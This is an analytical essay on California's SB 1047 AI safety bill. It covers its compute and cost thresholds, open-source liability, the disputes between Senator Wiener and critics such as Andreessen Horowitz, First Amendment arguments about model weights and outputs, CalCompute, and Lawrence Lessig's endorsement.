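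Under the enrolled text (the version sent to the governor), the operation and dollar tests apply together. The California Legislature defined a fine-tuned covered model as one made with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. In the $12 million case, the second fine-tuner passes the dollar test but has used less than half the necessary operations, so the company remains responsible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which defended the bill, mentioned only the $10 million figure for fine-tuning, so a reader could have concluded that the second fine-tuner was covered.

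The $1 million case exposes a drafting error. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a model fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the company's duties concerning derivatives do not apply to it. Nobody seems to have intended this. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, and Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, assigns cheap fine-tunes to the original developer. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech interpreted the definition as covering only fine-tunes above both limits. A court would probably still have held the company responsible, because its protocol had to cover the risks of all "post-training modifications", which include fine-tuning at any price. The company would also have been responsible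 for harms that its own release of the weights had materially enabled.

Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter of what the company paid. The company's model is still covered, because the bill fixes its cost at the start of training. But $12 million now buys 4.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to make the second fine-tuner a developer. Someone who spends $8 million can buy 3.2 × 10^25 operations, which would have made them a developer under the June committee text. They have no duties under the final text, because they have spent less than $10 million.

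The effect on new models is larger. If compute cost a quarter as much, another company could train a model with 10^26 operations for $25 million. The March text would have covered that model, but the final text would cover neither it nor any fine-tuned version of it. At that price, coverage would begin at 4 × 10^26 operations. The Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar ones, which rose only with inflation, so it could exempt more models but not extend the bill to cheaper ones. Mowshowitz expected compute to be cheap enough by January 2027 that the dollar tests alone would decide which models and fine-tunes the bill covered.

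The $10 million floor mainly helped people who build on open models, and Calvin presented it as protection for "the open-source ecosystem". Spending by different fine-tuners was not added together, so someone who modestly improved an already fine-tuned model would not take on duties because of what others had spent. But the floor did not help the company that released the weights, which kept any remaining responsibility when a fine-tuner spent too little to count as a developer.

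### Two changes that strengthened the speech objection

While easing the bill for open-source developers, Wiener also made two changes that gave free-speech critics more to object to. The first concerned information people could find without the model.

The March and early June versions of the bill counted a model's capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Committee staff thought this was too generous, writing that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill because its maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee replaced the comparison with an exemption for harms caused by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Its staff called this imperfect too, partly because the information might have come from another advanced AI model and partly because the exemption would give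 AI developers some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post.

The August text narrowed the exemption to information an "ordinary person" could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. Calvin explained the change with the example of a model that assembles obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Every paper may be public, but only an expert could find and combine them. This is a good safety argument, since the danger of such a model is that an attacker would no longer need that expertise. But the narrower exemption also meant that a developer could be answerable for a model that repeats and organises published science, though only where the result was a catastrophe. This brought the bill closer to regulating the content of lawful publications, in the same round of amendments that removed the perjury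 clause.

The second change made private filings public. The June version of the bill required developers to send their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division, which would publish summaries of its findings and anonymised incident reports. After Wiener removed the Division from the bill, developers had to publish their own protocols and audit reports and give the attorney general the full versions on request. They could remove material to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The annual statement of compliance, which included the developer's assessment of the harms its model might cause, still went only to the attorney general.

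Outside researchers could have learned more from published protocols than from the Division's summaries. But requiring a company to publish a document is more obviously compelled speech than requiring it to file one with a regulator. Some developers test for weapons risks with the federal government, and Ball warned in Hyperdimensional that the duty to show the attorney general unredacted documents might force them to disclose classified information.

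### The computing-cluster rules

The final text left in place the rules that EFF had called a threat to privacy. Cluster operators still had to collect and keep the same details about their largest customers, and a first violation could cost an operator $50,000.

Wiener and the committee made the attorney general the only recipient of records, since the Division no longer existed. They also added a clause letting operators take steps to avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold, for example by accepting a company's contact details instead of an employee's. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says operators would have to give the attorney general records of how they had complied, but not the customer records themselves. The bill itself is less definite, requiring "appropriate records of actions taken under this section".

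The shutdown rule for clusters arguably became less clear. The earlier text required operators to be able to shut down a customer's model "in the event of an emergency", which EFF found unclear. The June committee deleted that phrase. Operators still had to be able to shut down the machines, but the section no longer specified when they had to do so.

### Dean Ball's objection and the sponsors' reply

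Ball thought the August amendments had not fixed the main problem for open-source developers. A company that released a model's weights still had to take reasonable care that versions fine-tuned by others would not cause a critical harm, and Ball expected this to make open release of frontier models "challenging, if not impossible".

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that users could trick nearly any model of the time into giving instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, depending on how precise the instructions had to be. Courts would decide the required precision afterwards, so a developer could not know it in advance. The developer could try to make its weights harder to misuse, but this might also make the model less useful, and the bill did not specify how much usefulness a developer had to sacrifice.

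Ball also worried that a good safety plan would not protect a developer from liability. He had understood Anthropic to propose that the plan's quality should largely determine whether a developer was liable, but the final bill made it only one of several considerations. He feared that the result would be close to strict liability, under which a defendant is liable for harm however careful it has been. This overstates the bill, because the attorney general would still have had to show a lack of reasonable care. But the court would have considered how a developer's plan compared with those of its peers. A company that keeps its weights private can block users and update its filters, so an open developer might look careless by comparison simply for having released its weights.

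The annual statement to the attorney general raised a similar problem because developers had to assess the risk that their protocols would fail. Ball thought open developers would in effect have to write that their models were less secure than closed ones. The state could later use those statements against them.

Ball also pointed out that open-source software had developed under broad liability waivers, which typically let programmers give code away without being liable for what users do with it. The enrolled text voided such waivers where they covered liability for breaking the bill's rules, so a company releasing a covered model could not have escaped those rules by adding a disclaimer to its licence.

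The sponsors' main answer was that developers already had a duty to take reasonable care. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues that ordinary tort law already makes developers liable if they fail to do so, and that SB 1047 "provides more clarity". Wiener told Lawfare that people could sue AI developers "today", and Brookings published the same argument. It is a good answer to anyone who believed that the bill invented liability for AI, but a less convincing one to Ball. The bill would have added a public enforcer, penalties tied to the cost of training, and a prohibition that applied before anyone had suffered harm, whereas an ordinary negligence claim for damages can only follow harm.

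The campaign's question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it was safe enough. Ball replied in effect that nobody had agreed on such tests, and that the bill "mandates AI safety standards that simply do not exist". He accepted that a law like the amended SB 1047 would be among the gentlest responses if models became dangerous enough, but he saw no evidence that they had.

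To fully answer Ball's objection, Wiener would have had to free developers from responsibility as soon as someone else modified their models. Mowshowitz had argued against that in June. Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open model, so such a rule would in practice have left open models unregulated.

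## The case for rebutting: correcting the facts and answering the First Amendment argument

Opponents of SB 1047 made some false claims about the bill, and Scott Wiener could not correct them by amending it. He, the sponsors and legislative staff answered by pointing to its text. Three law professors separately answered the argument that the First Amendment forbade such a law.

### The exchange of letters

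In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May 2024, Wiener (2024) denied that the bill threatened anyone with prison for training or releasing a model, and described open source as "largely protected". The claims continued, and in late June the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, published on 1 July, Wiener (2024) went through the objections of that firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator one at a time. A few days later he told Fortune that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

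Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. In late September, two days before Newsom's veto, Brookings published its own fact-check of the most common claims made against the bill.

Three of the disputed claims mattered most to open-source developers and small companies. All three were nearer the truth in April than in August:

| Claim | Text of April 2024 | Text on 1 July | Text that passed |
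|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail | Yes, for a safety certification they knew to be false | Yes, for a compliance certification they knew to be false | No perjury clause |
| Developers must be able to shut down other people's copies | Yes, on a literal reading | Unclear | No |
| The bill covers start-ups | Possibly, since it set no minimum cost | Only those that spend $100 million on training or do very heavy fine-tuning | As in July, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |

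### Jail for developers

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", and he was right. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed a crime. Brookings agreed, and added that prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove.

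But the bill did contain a criminal penalty. Under the California Legislature's April text, developers had to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury, and a later version expressly extended the penalty to the annual certification of compliance. Andreessen Horowitz had claimed only that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on model developers. Wiener called that claim misleading, but it accurately described the text.

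In its August letter, the firm also explained why an honest executive might worry. A senior officer had to swear to two forecasts, the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. If the officer left out a remote danger, a prosecutor could later claim that the omission was deliberate. The Assembly committee had deleted the clause on good-faith errors in June, along with the safety finding, so by July only the general law of perjury protected developers.

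Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to respond by advising companies to list every conceivable risk, which would have made the certifications less useful to the state even if no prosecutor ever brought a case. Tech Policy Press dates the replacement of the criminal penalty with civil penalties to 15 August, so anyone who still warned of jail in September was describing an earlier version of the bill.

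### A built-in kill switch

For the June hearing, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". That was a fair description of the amendments the committee was proposing, but not of the April text. The April text covered copies of a model held by anyone, so a developer who had published its weights could have complied only by building in a remote switch.

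Wiener described the shutdown duty as narrower than the bill's text made it. In his May letter he wrote that the duty ended once a developer released a model, but the text contained no such limit. At a town hall soon afterwards, Transformer reported, he promised an amendment to clarify this. In July, after making that amendment, he wrote that "we believe the bill has never required" developers to keep control of derivatives they no longer held. That claim is hard to reconcile with the April definition. Brookings made a similar mistake when it wrote that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model. The 5 June version came close to that, but the April version did not.

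Andreessen Horowitz argued in August that the duty still applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". This was the flaw in the June definition, and it was why Brookings declined to call the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's claim that the kill switch would kill open-source AI a plain misrepresentation. Wiener had the better reading, because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy came under the clause that mentioned control. But a company facing a penalty of 10 percent of its development costs could reasonably want explicit wording, and Wiener added the missing words later that month.

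The firm's other arguments about the switch were weaker. It claimed that every developer would have to install one, since nobody can know before training whether the bill will cover a model. But a company knows before training whether it plans to spend $100 million on computing power. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they could a back door in encryption software, but that danger would not arise if a developer could turn off its own servers instead.

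Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce raised the more practical objection at the June hearing that the bill did not limit shutdowns to dangerous uses, so a company might have to switch off harmless products that ran on the same model, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The California Legislature's final text only partly addressed this, by directing developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

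### Burdens on start-ups

In May Wiener wrote that the bill did not apply to "the vast majority of startups". By July he wrote that it did not apply to start-ups at all. The May version was correct, because a start-up that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several companies it had funded had raised more than that.

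Critics had a stronger case before June, because a small company might eventually have built a cheap model that met the old performance test. MultiState expected the June changes to the definition to settle whether the bill covered smaller models.

Andreessen Horowitz also said the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". It was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations. This was a gap, since the price of computing power could fall, and Wiener added a minimum cost in August.

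The firm also made two clear mistakes. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill put its duties on developers and did not treat a person who made small changes as a developer. The original developer was responsible for those changes, which was what open-source groups disliked about the bill. The firm also counted three existing models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, that had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number would triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the companies behind those three models had trained them from scratch.

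A witness at the June hearing made the objection without misreading the bill. He spoke for a San Diego company that forecasts local weather for farmers and wineries, and he told the committee that its model "would not be covered by this bill in all honesty". But small companies build on large models, and he worried that his would suffer too if the state burdened the developers of those models or shut down a model because somebody else had misused it. Wiener could not answer him by citing the $100 million threshold, because he had already accepted that the bill did not cover his company's model.

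### Errors in Wiener's own letter

Wiener asked his critics to stick to "fact", so his own mistakes were damaging. The most serious was his claim that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. His May letter had described a power to stop a release that posed an imminent threat, before any catastrophe. Brookings confirms that until the August amendments, the state could have sued over negligent practices alone. This mattered especially to open developers, because publishing the weights might itself count as negligence.

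Wiener also argued that companies could not escape the bill by leaving the state, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention California, and the firm argued that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. That presumption might have helped a company that trained a model in Texas and only put the weights online, though not one that sold access to Californians.

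Wiener had a stronger argument when he said that people could already sue developers for negligence. The firm answered that contracts between developers and users usually prevent negligence claims for purely economic loss. But the victims of an attack on a power grid have no contract with the company whose model the attacker used, and the bill dealt mainly with deaths and physical destruction.

At the town hall, Ari Kagan of Economic Security answered another argument that the firm later made, that existing law already punishes people who build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. He said that making an attack illegal does not stop a terrorist organisation from carrying it out. By the time the state could prosecute anyone, the harm would have happened. His answer supported rules about safety testing, but it did not show which rules an open developer could meet.

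### The First Amendment argument

Andreessen Horowitz's letter objected on constitutional grounds that the bill burdened interstate commerce, regulated conduct outside California and used vague terms. It did not argue that model weights or outputs are speech. Others made that argument, and Wiener gave it little attention. "I don't think this is thought policing," he said at the town hall.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, who were outside the coalition, published the full answer to the First Amendment argument in Lawfare on 7 June 2024. They disagreed among themselves about whether SB 1047 was a good idea, which made them more persuasive than a sponsor would have been. They discussed the bill as it stood before the June amendments, when it required a developer either to certify that its model lacked hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their misuse.

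The professors accepted that courts should strike down some AI laws, such as one forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Their defence of SB 1047 depended on four premises: that model weights are not human expression, that a model's outputs are not the speech of its developer or user, that the bill regulated what models do rather than what they express, and that it would pass the constitutional test for such laws.

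### Weights as expression

Salib and his colleagues began by arguing that no person writes a model's weights, which a training process produces automatically, and that no person can read them. Leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court protects conduct as communication when someone intends "to convey a particularized message" and an audience is likely to understand it, and a file of weights seems to meet neither condition.

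Critics usually replied with *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the encryption cases on source code. But the courts in those cases reasoned that programmers write source code for one another to read. Nobody produces weights for that purpose. The *Bernstein* panel also stressed that it was not declaring all software expressive. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the opinion binds no court.

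The critics have better precedents. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court noted that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", neither of which conveys a particular message. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it treated creating and disseminating information as speech, even in a case about pharmacy records. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study is arguably sharing information in the same way. The argument will also get stronger as researchers get better at interpreting models.

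If the First Amendment protected every use of weights because they are information, it would also protect computer viruses, yet a state can surely punish someone who distributes a virus. The professors' premise is strong when people download weights to run them, but more doubtful when scientists exchange weights to study them.

### Outputs as speech

The professors made a similar argument about what models produce. The writer of a narrative video game uses software to tell players something in particular, while the developer of a chatbot wants it to be able to discuss almost anything, including subjects the developer has no knowledge of or opinion on. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which most OpenAI engineers are unfamiliar with. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI would choose someone else. The professors concluded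 that such statements are not communications from one human to another.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had reached a different conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They thought developers might have some speech rights, since companies decide how their models should respond. But they put more weight on users' rights to receive information and to use a tool to create speech. On this view, it does not matter that a chatbot has no opinions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court similarly protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda. The Court did not ask whether the foreign governments sending it had First Amendment rights.

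Salib and his colleagues acknowledged that listeners have rights but thought those rights justified only a lenient form of review. This is the weakest part of their case. A rule that bars a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon restricts what readers can learn based on content, and courts normally review such rules strictly. The state can reply that almost nobody has a legitimate need for those instructions, but then it is arguing that it may restrict protected speech, no longer that the output is unprotected.

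Courts have so far given some support to both sides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over the death of her teenage son. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She faulted the company for not explaining why words generated by a language model should count as speech. But she allowed it to rely on its users' First Amendment rights, the approach Volokh and his colleagues recommended. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appellate court decided the question.

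Courts have had less difficulty when a person publishes AI-generated material as their own. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a man who had used an AI-generated voice in a parody campaign video challenged a California law on election deepfakes, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025. The video expressed his views, so his choice of tool mattered little. SB 1047 concerned developers who release a model without knowing what anyone will ask it, so *Garcia* is the closer comparison.

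### Function and content

The professors next argued that even if weights have some expressive element, SB 1047 regulated them for what they do. A government may restrict the release of a dangerous tool without objecting to any idea it contains. The source-code cases help the state on this point. The appeals court in *Junger* told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, because code also makes a computer do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against posting it online. The critics' favourite precedents therefore establish that a court would have to examine the bill, but are much less informative about whether the bill would survive.

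The distinction between what a model does and what it expresses works well when a model carries out a cyberattack itself, because breaking into a computer is conduct. But the final text of SB 1047 also covered attacks for which a model gave "precise instructions". An instruction works by telling somebody something, so in those cases the state cannot easily separate what the model does from what it expresses.

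The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach banned foreign organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully, and the government argued that the law against assisting such groups regulated only conduct. The Court disagreed because the plaintiffs would have broken the law by communicating. It applied a stricter standard than intermediate scrutiny but still upheld the law.

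Salib and his colleagues listed help for foreign terrorists and speech that is part of a crime among the kinds of speech that government may restrict. They thought the capabilities covered by SB 1047 would "almost certainly" belong in one of these categories. That was too confident. The speakers in *Holder* would have worked directly with organisations they knew the government had banned, whereas a company that publishes weights usually does not know who will download them and does not intend to help a criminal. The state would have a good argument that instructions for mass killing have almost no value as speech, but it would be asking a court to extend the existing exceptions.

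### Intermediate scrutiny

If a court accepted that the bill mainly regulated function, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would have to show that the law serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary, though it need not choose the least restrictive method available. The professors noted that the Supreme Court had found even access to broadcast television important enough, and preventing mass casualties obviously qualifies.

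California's difficulty would have been providing evidence of harm. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court required the government to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural". Assembly staff said SB 1047 was about models "not yet known to exist". Wiener wrote in May that current models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that frontier models might never have them. He meant to reassure developers that they would face few burdens, but a lawyer challenging the bill could have quoted him to argue that the danger was speculative.

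A later decision, *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), helps the state. The Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's prediction about how China might use Americans' data without waiting for the harm to happen. But it was deferring to Congress and the president on national security, and a state legislature could not count on the same deference.

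SB 1047 would also have stopped some releases before they happened. The professors compared this with a ban on outdoor fires during a drought. The ban temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies, but nobody thinks it violates the First Amendment. They applied the same reasoning to a model that failed a safety test because users could trick it into designing a weapon. The developer would have to add effective controls or shelve the model until safety research improved.

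The comparison suits closed models better than open ones. A drought ends, but the ban might never end for a developer that publishes its weights. The professors acknowledged that nobody had a reliable way to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, and such a developer has even less control. They accepted that the bill would be vulnerable if California set deliberately impossible standards, but did not explain what would follow if the state set a reasonable standard that open developers still could not meet.

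The argument refutes the broad claim that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because code is speech, but it does not show that every application of the bill would have survived a First Amendment challenge. The ban on releasing a model that could carry out attacks by itself would have been easy to defend, while liability for a model that only gave instructions would have been harder.

### Open source in the two rebuttals

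The lawyers and the senator gave different accounts of how the bill would affect open models. Salib and his colleagues thought a developer probably could not keep the required precautions in place after releasing a model's weights. They concluded that "the bill does restrict some open sourcing", though only where the developer could not certify that the model was safe. Less than a month later, Wiener wrote that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development".

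The June amendments do not explain the difference, because although they narrowed the duties on shutdown and fine-tuning, they tightened the ban on dangerous releases. A developer could not publish an open model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and preventing such releases was a large part of the bill's purpose.

Brookings defended the bill but agreed with the lawyers on this point. People could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a company failed to take reasonable care if it released a dangerous model's weights without restriction.

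Wiener listed several protections for open source in his July letter, including an advisory committee and a seat on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division. Andreessen Horowitz replied that these offered no exemption. The committee could recommend tax credits, but the legislature would have had to pass them separately, and the committee's guidelines might give courts another standard to hold open developers to. The firm overlooked the limits on shutdown and on responsibility for fine-tuned models, which did help open developers, but it was right that a board seat does not permit anyone to release a model.

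Encode Justice repeated Wiener's message in August. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president for political affairs, answered nine House Democrats who opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi. He correctly told them that SB 1047 did not require developers to follow federal testing guidance, only to consider it. He called the suggestion that the bill would slow open-source innovation "inaccurate," citing the shutdown and fine-tuning limits and the planned public computing cluster. He did not mention the duty of care that applied when a company released its weights.

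Wiener could have said, in line with the lawyers' account, that the bill would leave nearly all open releases alone and stop the few that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He came close in his May letter, where he promised to protect open sourcing "in the vast majority of cases". That promise was less comforting than the July version, but critics could not have refuted it by reading the bill.

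### Rebuttal as a strategy

The best reason to answer a false claim is that legislators may otherwise amend a bill to satisfy it. Brookings thought this had happened to SB-1047's safety standard. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse of their models, and Caltech researchers called the task "virtually impossible". But by the time the Caltech letter appeared, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which expressly did not mean certainty. Brookings concluded that the misreading probably contributed to that standard's removal in August, and that its replacement, reasonable care, was likely to produce less rigorous safety work.

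This may overstate the role of the misreading. Mozilla and its allies had fairly asked for a clearer standard, and people who had read the stricter April wording could understandably call it a guarantee. Still, a sponsor who amends a bill to answer a false claim makes a concession, and the claim may keep spreading.

A concession can also look like an admission that the critics were right. When Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty, opponents could reasonably ask why he had needed to if they had been wrong. He tried to avoid this by presenting the amendment as a clarification of what he had "always" intended. That may have been his intent, but the April text did not reflect it, and critics who had read that text carefully had no reason to accept the correction. He might have done better to admit that the drafting was wrong and point out that he had fixed it.

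Rebuttal is less useful with a critic who understands the bill and wants it changed. At the June hearing, EFF's representative registered the group's position as support if amended. Two weeks later, Wiener published his long letter to the investors, in which he invited anyone who found the bill's language unclear to suggest alternatives. EFF had already listed the unclear terms in March, and the letter did not mention EFF's privacy complaint.

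## The case for recruiting: bringing open-source and civil-liberties people into the coalition

Wiener and the sponsoring groups wanted SB 1047 to pass, so a sceptical legislator could discount their amendments and arguments. A civil-liberties lawyer or open-source developer who backed the bill with nothing to gain from it would have been harder to dismiss. The lack of such supporters left industry groups to speak for free expression. When Chamber of Progress called the bill a prior restraint, Wiener could not name a free-speech organisation that disagreed.

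Recruits can also catch mistakes early. EFF pointed out the undefined terms in SB 1047 less than two months after Wiener introduced it, and open-source developers knew they could not shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. If people from either field had helped draft the bill, the published version might never have seemed to require such shutdowns.

A sponsor may also be able to win an endorsement without weakening the bill, though this is truer of individuals than of organisations. To win over EFF, for example, Wiener would have had to refocus SB 1047 on CalCompute and give up nearly all of its safety rules.

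### An advisory committee, a board seat and public meetings

SB 1047 offered open-source developers something from the start. When Wiener introduced it in February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced an advisory council to "advocate for and support safe and secure open-source AI development". By June this had become an advisory committee with three tasks, which the Assembly committee's analysis sets out:

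- issuing guidelines on how to evaluate open-source models that could not cause or enable a critical harm
- advising the legislature on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of open-source models that the bill did not cover
- advising the Frontier Model Division on future policy and legislation affecting open source

The first two tasks offered little to a company that wanted to release a covered model, because it could not have received the tax credits and the guidelines would not have helped it decide what to do about a dangerous model. The committee apparently disappeared in August along with the Division, which was to appoint it. Calvin's list of the main tasks that passed to the Government Operations Agency does not include the committee.

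The seat on the Board of Frontier Models was a more serious offer. The Assembly committee created the board in June because it was giving the Division new powers to change the compute thresholds and accredit auditors. Staff wanted people with different perspectives to supervise the Division so that its work stayed "fair and free of bias". The governor would appoint one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, all subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would choose the other two. The final bill enlarged the board to nine members but still reserved one seat for open source.

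In March, EFF had asked Wiener to consider building ways for affected people to give "ongoing input" into the bill, to guard against industry capture. The board partly met this request, but it reserved a seat for the industry and none for a civil-liberties or privacy group, although legislative leaders could have appointed someone from such a group.

Wiener also sought out critics in person. He told Lawfare that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 solely to get feedback from investors, activists and others. In his May 2024 letter, he said he had met many people from the open-source community. He later discussed the bill on a panel with Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software companies Anyscale and Databricks, according to The AI Conference's *Scott Wiener*.

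The town hall that followed his May letter had the clearest results. Transformer reported that he promised changes there on training cost, shutdown and fine-tuning, and all of them appeared in some form in the bill's 5 June text.

Ari Kagan gave a weaker assurance at the town hall. He said the attorney general would pursue only "extraordinarily important cases" because the office had little capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. That was a reasonable prediction, but it would not have bound any attorney general, and a company deciding whether to publish weights has to consider what the law allows the office to pursue.

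The meetings improved the bill without winning endorsements from the main open-source organisations. In an August letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face thanked Wiener's team for its willingness to engage but called for significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". EFF had also thanked the sponsors for their discussions while declining to support the bill as written.

### CalCompute

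Critics of the bill liked CalCompute best, a proposal meant to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power that only large companies could afford. After the Senate vote in May 2024, one of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action (2024), issued a statement whose subtitle mentioned only CalCompute. Mozilla and its allies also applauded the proposal, but cheaper computing would not have changed developers' responsibility for the weights they released.

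EFF supported the cluster only if the state fully funded it, and warned against tying it to private companies "through contracts or other secretive agreements". Wiener planned to combine public and private money, and the June text let the state's Department of Technology accept private donations. He therefore offered EFF the project it had asked for, but without the financial independence it considered essential.

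The project also shrank. In April 2024, the bill called for creating a public cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The June text required the Department of Technology to create one with consultants' help. The final version only set up a consortium to develop a framework for the cluster, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the later bill.

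The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter of 27 August signed by eight groups, complained that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist. The groups were right about the text, but a fully funded cluster would not have won them over, because their main objection was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The signatories included Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, a trade association that often challenges state internet laws on First Amendment grounds, but the letter made no free-speech argument.

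SB 53 revived CalCompute as another planning exercise, which would begin only if the legislature provided money. The consortium has 14 seats, none of them reserved for open source: four for universities and national laboratories, four for technology experts, three for labour organisations, and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups. The July 2025 version did address one of EFF's worries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the consortium would have to describe any proposed contracts with outside organisations in detail. That version would still have allowed private donations if the University of California hosted the cluster.

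Supporters continued to describe CalCompute as though the bill would build it. In a July 2025 release by Encode AI (2025), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that SB 53 "would create a public option for cloud computing". In September, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said that the bill "establishes a public cloud compute cluster". The bill asked for a report by 1 January 2027, which gives researchers who need computing power much less reason to support it.

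### Lawrence Lessig's endorsement

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, had the best credentials in open source and civil liberties of any SB 1047 supporter. He founded Creative Commons, which publishes licences that let people share and adapt creative work, and is a former board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Free Software Foundation, according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*.

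On 7 August 2024, Lessig and three computer scientists wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature, calling SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The signature line identified Lessig as the founder of Creative Commons, but the letter did not discuss open source or free speech. The four mainly argued that the risks were serious and that the bill would not drive start-ups out of California. Mozilla and its allies sent their critical letter the next day.

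Lessig (2024) answered the open-source objections in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, published on 30 August, when the bill had passed both houses and was awaiting Newsom's decision. Members of Congress had said that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse. Lessig replied that developers would owe only reasonable care, and only against critical harms. He thought the liability waivers in open-source licences might well be sensible for ordinary economic losses, but he saw no good reason to excuse software developers from a duty that everyone else owes when the possible result is mass death. This was his best argument, and it was more persuasive coming from the founder of Creative Commons than it would have been from a sponsor.

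His defence of the shutdown rule was less successful. He compared the rule to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid, and argued that businesses would be more willing to build on an open model if someone could stop it in an emergency. But he had just explained that the rule covered only models the developer controlled, so it would not have provided an emergency stop for a business running its own downloaded copy.

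He also wrote that nothing in the bill would "restrict access" to open models. That claim overlooked the bill's ban on risky releases and was odd coming from him. A month earlier, he had argued in The Economist that the risk of releasing highly capable models is at some point "clearly too great", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024). Given that view, he would have answered open-source critics better by defending the restriction than by denying it.

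Lessig was already worried about open weights and was representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, and nothing suggests that the advisory committee, the board seat or the amendments won him over. He told Transformer that releasing weights was like giving away a bomb without necessarily having a way to defuse it. He still valued open models, especially for developing countries, and said he might worry less if chips had kill switches and users could not strip out safeguards. His endorsement showed legislators that someone could believe in open-source software and still support the bill, but it was less likely to persuade open-source developers who did not share his view of the risk.

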